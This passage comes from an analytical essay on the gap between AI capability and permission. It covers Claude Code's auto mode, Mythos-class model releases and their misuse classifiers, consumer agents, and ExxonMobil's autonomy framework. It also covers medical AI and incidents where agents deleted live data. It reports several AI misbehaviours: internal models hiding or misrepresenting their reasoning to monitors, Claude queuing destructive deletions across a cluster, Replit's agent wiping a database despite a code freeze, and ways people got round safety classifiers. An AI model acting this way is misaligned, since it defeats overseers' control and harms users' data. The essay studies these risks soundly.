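These percentages describe flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm, and 3,000 automatic sessions, of which 72 did. Automatic approval would then be slightly more harmful per session, with Anthropic's percentages unchanged. Automatic approval comes out worse whenever the system flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The announcement does not give the flagging rates, so readers cannot rule this out. If the system flags automatic sessions less often than manual ones, the advantage of automatic approval is larger than it appears.

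The two groups of sessions probably also contained different work. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some people turned it off when the stakes were high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but turns it off for work on live infrastructure, where he verifies each of the agent's actions by hand. If many people do this, the sessions that could damage a live database are disproportionately manual, and manual approval will look worse than it is.

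Anthropic recommends what Kunsman does. Its August announcement advised users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic had just found that human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but someone who switches to manual approval for one delicate job may catch more, because they have decided to pay attention and see far fewer prompts than a person who has to approve everything all day. Automatic approval may therefore improve the remaining human reviews by taking over the routine ones, but neither of Anthropic's comparisons tested that.

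### How much more work got done

According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with automatic approval as it did under the old default. Part of that increase comes from removing the approval prompts, since each prompt was an interruption. An agent that did the same work with fewer prompts would score higher on this measure.

Output rose much less. Anthropic reported that, among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). In the announcement, Anthropic didn't explain who these users were compared with. Since they had chosen auto mode, they may already have been more enthusiastic about the agent or more productive. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests. Automatic approval itself could easily have caused an increase of less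 than 25%.

The agent ran nine times as long without a pause, but output rose by only a quarter, which suggests that waiting for approval was not the main limit. Much of the remaining limit probably lies with people, who still have to decide what they want and review what they get. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The run was productive, but somebody still had to read the pull requests in the morning. Zhou's team gives agents such overnight jobs when a clear measurement shows whether the result is getting better or worse, but many jobs have none.

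### Tooling, trust and a change of default

Claude Code's history supports one part of Premise 2 more than the other. Permission can change quickly. Anthropic moved automatic approval from a preview on one plan to the default on all plans in about six months, and gave subscribers a week's notice. The change is also easy to reverse. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, so that new sessions start with approval prompts again.

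The claim that permission is the *main* limit has less support, because output rose so little. Anthropic's February comparison with a nearly five-hour time horizon concerned Claude Opus 4.5, which auto mode does not support on any provider, so the switch did not simply release the capability Anthropic had pointed to. The extra permission went to newer models, which means that better models and looser permissions arrived together.

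Tooling, the first of the three causes in premise 3, has strong support. Engineers at Nuro disliked permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks altogether. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute there that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a human. Once Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou dropped the project and began using auto mode for all coding work. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. These examples show why a company might refuse bypass mode but accept auto mode. Anthropic chose them for its own publicity, so they aren't evidence of how common such decisions were.

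The check also had to let ordinary actions through, or it would have brought the interruptions back. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 such actions by the company's employees.

A tool of this kind also makes the agent more reliable, besides releasing capability that was already there. Anthropic described an incident among its own staff in which Claude, during a long session, tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran. An agent that sometimes does this is not reliable enough to run unsupervised on a large computing cluster, but the same agent with a good check might be. For jobs like that one, the agent alone had no overhang, and the reliability added by the check justified the wider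 permission.

The evidence that growing trust caused the change is weaker. People who approve 97% of requests may trust the agent, or they may be tired of being asked. Lee and See distinguish trusting automation from relying on it, and approval fatigue produces reliance without any increase in trust. Zhou reported using auto mode to avoid sitting and clicking approve all the time. Users who did explain their trust limited it to particular jobs. Zhou still reviews the comments that Claude writes on other people's code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

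Anthropic changed the setting for the many users who had never touched it. Unless these users changed it back, their agents had more permission from the next session on, even though the users' trust in them may not have changed.

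## Releases under competition, from Claude Mythos to consumer agents

Competition, the last of the three causes in premise 3, has released capability if a company let its agents do more, or let more people use them, sooner than it would have without rivals. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, but outsiders can check its stated reasons against the timing of its decisions and what it still holds back. Two sets of releases in 2026 allow such a check. Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, then released another of the same class to the public nine weeks later. In the fall, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched personal agents within about a month and a half.

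### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model was also good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system or damage it.

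Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Under this program, Project Glasswing, they would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic would cover up to $100 million of that use. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It set no measurable threshold for those safeguards.

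This restriction, unlike an approval prompt, limited who could use the agent. Lifting it still counts as a release because the capability already exists.

### How large the jump was

Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's abilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about how well the model writes exploits and how well it finds flaws.

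Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had put the two models level, but they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

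The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before trying Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

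Overall, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Anthropic had a lead of only seven months. If other developers merely kept to the trend, they would have comparable models around November 2026, or as early as July at the short end of Epoch AI's interval. Until then, Anthropic could decide alone whether the public got this level of hacking ability.

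### What Anthropic released and what it kept back

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join the project. A week later the company launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect misuse) flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

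| Launch in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | $25/$125 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards | $10/$50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity safeguards | $10/$50 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Everyone, with safeguards | $8/$40 |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research | $8/$40 |

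(A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.)

The public therefore got most of what the model could do, including its ability to work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, but not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months. The public still lacked the hacking ability in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave misuse as the reason for Fable's safeguards. Access to the less restricted model has widened, though, from about 50 organizations in April to a program, expanded in October, in which any qualifying security team can apply for one of three levels of access.

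On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

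Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws in the company's tests, so the method had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

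### Did rivals set the date?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling a public version in under three months. The company seems to have been in a hurry. It said it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Anthropic did not say that rivals were the reason, but OpenAI was close behind with GPT-5.5, and without competitors Anthropic would have had less reason to rush.

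Anthropic's own explanation was that the safeguards had become good enough. There is some evidence for this. In a bug bounty, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behavior, and had not found one. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Because Anthropic had set no threshold in April, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards met the intended standard or Anthropic lowered it.

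In its hurry to release Fable 5, Anthropic made the safeguards too broad. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model because it had not had time to build anything more precise. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have made the safeguards narrow to avoid annoying customers. The rush made Fable 5 a worse product for biologists, but there is little sign that it made the model more dangerous.

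OpenAI was also restricting its models in much the same way. Axios reported that the company gave unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. If competition were forcing companies to release whatever they had, one of the two should have dropped these limits to win customers.

Lower costs may have helped too. Fable 5's price was less than half that of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller profit. Computing capacity was clearly a constraint. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscription plans would include the model for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for each use until Anthropic had more capacity.

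Anthropic covertly limited how useful Fable 5 was for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company walked back the policy the day after the launch because researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage". These customers could have switched to OpenAI or Google, so competition may be part of why their complaints worked.

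Competition and safeguards are compatible explanations, since pressure to release a model is also a reason to build the safeguards that make a release defensible. Most likely, competition brought the date forward and Anthropic's worries about misuse determined what it released. Premise 3 requires only that competition brought the date forward. The overhang argument as a whole also requires protection to lag behind, and in this case the protection arrived with the release.

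### OpenClaw, Muse and Dots

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers reach it through servers that Anthropic and its partners control. No company can withdraw OpenClaw that way. It is an open-source agent that spread in early 2026, and anyone can copy and change its code, including any rule that makes the agent ask before it acts. Even a cautious developer therefore can't stop users from giving it more permission.

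Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are consumer products. Both are proactive, meaning they can start work without a request. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. The number of accounts doesn't show how much autonomy people give Muse, because it includes both people who never connected their email and people who let Muse run their calendar.

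OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases if the user gives it access to the necessary accounts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the dot does on its own and can pause it at any time.

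Spending money is more restricted. In the US, users approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the store's price-match policy without being prompted, but starts a refund request only once the user approves.

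At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots. On November 18, OpenAI made Dots available to companies on the Enterprise plan unless their administrators opted out. This release came through a changed default, as with Claude Code. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. These changes gave many more people an agent that could act for them, but gave existing dots no new permissions.

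OpenAI attributed the timing to cost. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots had started with Pro subscribers because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. In early November, an OpenAI executive told Fortune that offering Dots to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency. Two weeks before the December expansion, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said could do harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at launch. The Plus plan costs one-fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan, so the drop in cost on those tasks was larger than the drop in price from Pro to Plus. The one-seventh figure comes from OpenAI's own benchmark, but it fits the timing well.

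The close timing of the launches suggests competition, but it has other possible explanations. Muse opened for sign-ups in early September, OpenAI's Dots followed at the end of the month, and on October 21 Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, which MacRumors called its "answer" to the other two. Three weeks is too short to build something like Dots, and OpenAI unveiled it at its annual developer event, which would have happened with or without Muse. All three companies may have found at about the same time that their models had become good enough. OpenAI also often starts new features on its expensive plans and widens access later, as it did with its coding agent Codex in 2025.

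Competition explains the December price better than it explains the September launch. Meta had signed up 10 million people, who were getting used to Muse while Dots stayed at $100. OpenAI was also struggling to reach a $20 billion funding target, according to Forlini. That made growth more valuable but computing bills harder to bear. Competition from Meta made the expansion urgent, but without cheaper models OpenAI would probably have had to keep Dots expensive.

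### Unused capability as a lost benefit

OpenAI had been arguing since January that people should use more of what AI can do. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The paper treats unused capability as lost productivity for people and countries rather than as a potential source of harm.

According to the report, a typical power user uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. OpenAI calculated this headline figure by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, and comparing the Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile with the median Plus subscriber. Heavy users also got nearly three times as much reasoning per message. On a multiplicative scale, harder questions therefore account for more than half of the sevenfold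 difference, and sending more messages accounts for the rest.

OpenAI's measure compares users with one another, so it does not show the size of an overhang, which is a gap between people and the technology. OpenAI acknowledged that the measure does not capture the true limit of what the tools can do. Many products have customers who use them seven times as much as the median customer. The median customer is not necessarily missing anything, since someone who wants help with a few letters a month does not need more reasoning.

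Token counts are also a poor substitute for measuring results, because they measure effort. When OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, it said its new models did better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A person who switched to a model that needed less reasoning for the same job would get the same work done, but the overhang would appear to have grown by the January measure.

Some of OpenAI's other figures are more persuasive. Among people who used a paid Enterprise account at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. They already had access, and some of them would almost certainly have benefited. OpenAI also cited a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That may be because the features save time, or because people whose work suits AI both use it more and gain more from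 it.

One of OpenAI's examples involves no extra autonomy. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor, uses ChatGPT to draft replies to patients, then reviews and personalizes them. She estimates that using ChatGPT saves a third of her time.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Much of the report promotes OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the program, warned in the accompanying post, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), that a few countries would pull ahead while others risked falling behind in ways that would be difficult to reverse. He was appealing to competition between countries, and OpenAI supplies what they would be competing to adopt. The company stands to gain from upgrades, business customers and national contracts. Heavier use alone does not necessarily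 help it, because a heavy user on a flat $20 plan costs OpenAI more than a light one. OpenAI also limited what people could use by withholding its most autonomous consumer product for two months from Plus subscribers, the group whose light use it had measured in January.

### The models still inside the companies

By November, the largest stock of withheld capability was probably in unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of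 it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean almost any number in companies of this size. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply, as Mills reported it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

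A model that its own developers can't control is not reliable, however good it is at mathematics, so releasing it with broad permissions would create excess permission rather than reduce an overhang. Withholding a model from the public doesn't leave its capability unused either, since the companies use such models themselves. One option under debate was to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

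Two of the fiercest competitors in the industry were both withholding their best products, which shows that competition does not always force a release, at least not immediately. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would eventually choose profits over safety. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, so it now also answers to outside shareholders. Each company can wait more easily while the other does too. If one released its strongest model, the other would start losing customers, and holding back would become much more expensive.

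## Agents held below their capability at ExxonMobil and in medicine

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models that they could not yet control or safeguard. Other organizations restrict agents already in use and consider this good management. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, argues for such restrictions. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval before starting. It argues that a gap between what an agent can do and what it may do is "not a deficiency; it is a deliberate governance choice".

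### How ExxonMobil sets permission

The framework rates an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns and return a result | Carry out one limited task when a human calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Advise, while humans take every action |
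| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a human has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or other protection against harm |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Run an entire operation | Make and carry out decisions under policies that humans set in advance |

The capability rating limits the permission an agent can have, so a C3 agent can be given A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the agent could do, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission. If it is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. ExxonMobil's staff expect most real agents to operate between A1 and A3. They leave the definition of acceptable risk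 to each company's procedures, so two companies could agree on an agent's capability and still give it different permissions.

One of the two examples is an agent that repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. When a user requests a repair, one component finds the missing data, another searches the logs for the cause, and a third starts a repair job. Each component is rated C3, but together they break a goal into steps and carry them out, so ExxonMobil rated the whole system C4. That made A4 the highest level of autonomy it could be given.

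ExxonMobil deployed the agent at A3 because it can start backfill jobs, which fill in missing past data. Without supervision, such a job could corrupt other systems that use the data, lower the data's quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. At A3, a human supervisor approves consequential actions, monitors the results and can step in.

ExxonMobil also judged A2 workable, where the agent would recommend repairs and employees would run the jobs themselves. A company could start at A2, move up to A3 once it had better ways to undo mistakes, and return to A2 if conditions changed, without rating the agent's capability again.

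The argument for allowing A3 is that staff can check the agent's output against the true data and reverse its repairs. But staff can reverse a bad repair only if they notice it, and ExxonMobil lists unnoticed damage as one of the dangers.

The other example is an agent that advises engineers on oil and gas wells, work that requires staff to review about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil rated it C3 but allowed it only A2. There is no independent record of the right answer to check its advice against, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

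Neither gap is necessarily an overhang. The C levels describe the kind of work an agent can do, not how often it succeeds, and ExxonMobil published no success rates for either agent. The company limited each component of the data agent to three or four steps of reasoning because language models are less reliable over longer chains. A3 may be all the permission the agent's reliability justifies if it would get one backfill in 20 wrong, but if it would get only one in 10,000 wrong, the approvals probably aren't worth the effort. ExxonMobil's choice was deliberate, but outsiders can't tell whether it was right without knowing the error rates.

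### Low autonomy in American healthcare

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, found even tighter limits in medicine. Between August and December 2025, they interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop healthcare AI, introduce it into hospitals or use it. They recruited some participants through referrals from others, and stopped recruiting when new interviews raised no new themes. They analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, building their categories from what people said instead of starting with a hypothesis.

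Nearly every participant said current systems need constant human oversight. One called them "0% autonomous". Agents had done best at writing up clinical notes and at administrative work such as billing, where mistakes are less dangerous. One participant described an assistant that cuts the time a clinician needs to program a brain implant from 15 minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

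Aránguiz Dias and colleagues concluded that systems marketed as increasingly agentic were operating with "decreasing autonomy". Their interviews show that autonomy was low, but not that it was falling, because they relied on participants' accounts and did not measure any system's autonomy at two different times. The sample also leaned toward people with technical backgrounds, and the participant list identifies only two clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner.

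Participants gave several reasons for the limits, and only some of them imply unused capability. A surgeon may refuse to rely on even a good tool because the surgeon is legally responsible for the result. But when another participant asked a group of agents how many clinical trials a patient was eligible for, the agents sometimes answered four and sometimes zero, so keeping them under supervision doesn't leave capability unused. Other tools did not fit the way hospitals work. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that only fills in forms can't complete the job, whatever its permissions.

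### MAI-DxO's results in simulated cases

The medical systems that participants described in 2025 were weaker than the best ones a year later. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI examines all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask and which tests to order, then revise their hypotheses as results come in.

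*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test that Microsoft used. The system first sees a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, and can then ask questions and order tests. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case report, and makes up a realistic test result if the report doesn't contain one. When the system gives its final diagnosis, a judge scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

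On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The size of the advantage depends on who the physicians are and what resources they can use. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version got up to 85% of the journal's cases right, more than four times the physicians' rate. In the new study, the ratio is 2.3 when physicians can look things up. 박 also relays an objection from TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A panel of specialists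 might have come much closer to 83%.

Still, the study is good evidence of capability. Choosing the next question or test is a large part of diagnosis, and older benchmarks that present all the facts at once don't measure it. The emergency result matters more for ordinary care than the journal cases, which are unusual by design.

The study is much weaker evidence that MAI-DxO could work alone. The gatekeeper answers from a report that clinicians wrote after working on the case, while a real patient may forget a symptom or be unable to speak. Unnecessary tests in the study cost simulated money but can't injure anyone. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were, or whether MAI-DxO was less confident about them. Without that difference in confidence, someone would have to check every diagnosis instead of only the cases MAI-DxO handed over as uncertain.

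*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, similarly argues that most studies comparing AI with physicians use simulated cases, which don't establish that a system is safe or effective in real patient care. Microsoft is preparing to test its diagnostic system in real patient care with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. 박 reported that the study had begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) described it as planned.

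### When the more accurate system may only advise

If the emergency results held up in a real hospital, MAI-DxO would misdiagnose 20 out of 100 patients, and physicians working without it would misdiagnose 53. If MAI-DxO could only advise, the number of misdiagnoses would depend on how well physicians used its advice.

Let *r* be the share of MAI-DxO's correct diagnoses that physicians replace with wrong ones, and *c* the share of its wrong diagnoses that they correct. The number of patients with a correct final diagnosis is then:

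80 × (1 − *r*) + 20 × *c*

This is higher than 80 only if *c* is more than four times *r*. Physicians who overrule 5% of the correct diagnoses would have to correct more than 20% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy. The required ratio rises with the system's accuracy, and at 95% *c* would have to be more than 19 times *r*.

Some evidence suggests that physicians don't make full use of AI advice. A study published in *Science* in April 2026 compared physicians with OpenAI's GPT-4 and the newer o1-preview. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* reports that the study included six diagnostic cases that had never been public. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using GPT-4 and 74% for physicians using conventional resources. These scores suggest that the physicians ignored most of GPT-4's help, but there were only six cases, and none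 of the differences was statistically significant.

In a more famous comparison from the same study, on managing a patient's care, o1-preview scored 89%, physicians using GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The physicians had the weaker model, so the 48-point gap between them and o1-preview doesn't measure what is lost when AI only advises; GPT-4 alone scored only one point higher than they did. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* adds that the scoring gave points for up to 22 items and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a model could score well by listing everything. The AI had a smaller lead at triage in real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, where it scored 67% and two senior physicians scored 50% to 55% with little information available.

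The formula counts every mistake equally, which favors letting the system act alone. If physicians catch fatal errors but introduce more minor ones, patients may be better off even though fewer diagnoses are correct. Physician review also limits how widely a flaw in the system causes harm. One physician's blind spot affects that physician's patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used system could affect patients in every hospital that lets it act alone.

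Human review also makes it clear whom a patient can hold responsible, though this can be unfair to physicians. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law that holds physicians responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice.

For now, the case for keeping such systems advisory is stronger, since nobody knows *r* or *c* for MAI-DxO with real patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians of the April study, also recommends using the models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients whose outcomes aren't yet known. But if the hospital study confirms an advantage of around 33 points, many patients would miss out on a correct diagnosis each year that physicians ignore the advice.

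### Limits set by law and accountability

ExxonMobil limits its data agent through company policy, which it can change on its own. In medicine, the law also restricts what an agent may do. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats such requirements as hard limits on autonomy because they reserve certain decisions for people.

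The oversight duty requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, but it does not require a human to approve every action. A deployer can therefore comply in different ways, some of which give up less of the agent's capability than others. Safin and Balta suggest that an agent with read-only access could run unattended even under strict rules, since it can't change any records. An agent that needs write access could draft an entry for an official to review before it becomes final.

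The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. When the Act passed in 2024, the second group included most diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

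The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so changing the law took about eight months, only about two months longer than Claude Code's switch to automatic approval. That switch gave agents new permission at once, but the EU's delay gave hospital agents none, because medical device rules, malpractice law and the hospitals' own policies still applied. Even if a government repealed its oversight rules overnight, each hospital would have to decide whether to trust the system and accept the liability.

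Regulators can also lift a limit for one task at a time. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The authorization covered no other diagnosis. MAI-DxO could gain autonomy in the same way, starting with a few conditions where a trial had shown it to be reliable.

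ExxonMobil could move much faster, because raising the data agent from A3 to A4 would take an internal decision and some changes to its access controls. Under the deployment framework *AI-GRACE*, a deployer may narrow an agent's permission at once but needs a new decision to widen it, and an incident-free record counts in the agent's favor only if the deployer would have detected failures. These rules slow a release, but a company that adopted them voluntarily can drop them.

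If a diagnostic system is right four times out of five, busy physicians may begin to accept whatever it recommends, as users did with approval prompts in Claude Code. The system would then in effect be making the diagnoses, even though the hospital's policy still described it as an adviser. Malpractice law could speed this up if courts began to hold physicians liable more often for ignoring good advice than for following bad advice. The EU's oversight duty covers this danger by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but the duty is not due to apply to medical devices until August 2028.

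## Deleted databases and an outage from agents given too much access

ExxonMobil restricted its data agent partly because a bad repair could cause unnoticed damage. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents could change live systems with far fewer precautions. Two of the agents deleted a company's customer data. The third reportedly deleted the environment behind an Amazon cloud service and caused a 13-hour outage.

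Lasting damage of this kind has three causes: an unreliable agent, access wider than the task needs, and no quick way to undo mistakes. Access here means what an agent's passwords and other credentials let it do, regardless of its instructions. In two of the incidents, the people involved disagreed about which cause mattered most.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the software business. He was using an agent from Replit that does most of the programming from a customer's description in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin's post about the deletion, which SFist (2025) reproduced, is dated July 18.

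Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so it was only a request to the agent. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and real customers. SaaStr's team had assumed there were two. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the shared database.

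Lemkin's only safeguard was an instruction telling the agent not to change anything, and an instruction limits an agent only as far as the agent reliably follows it.

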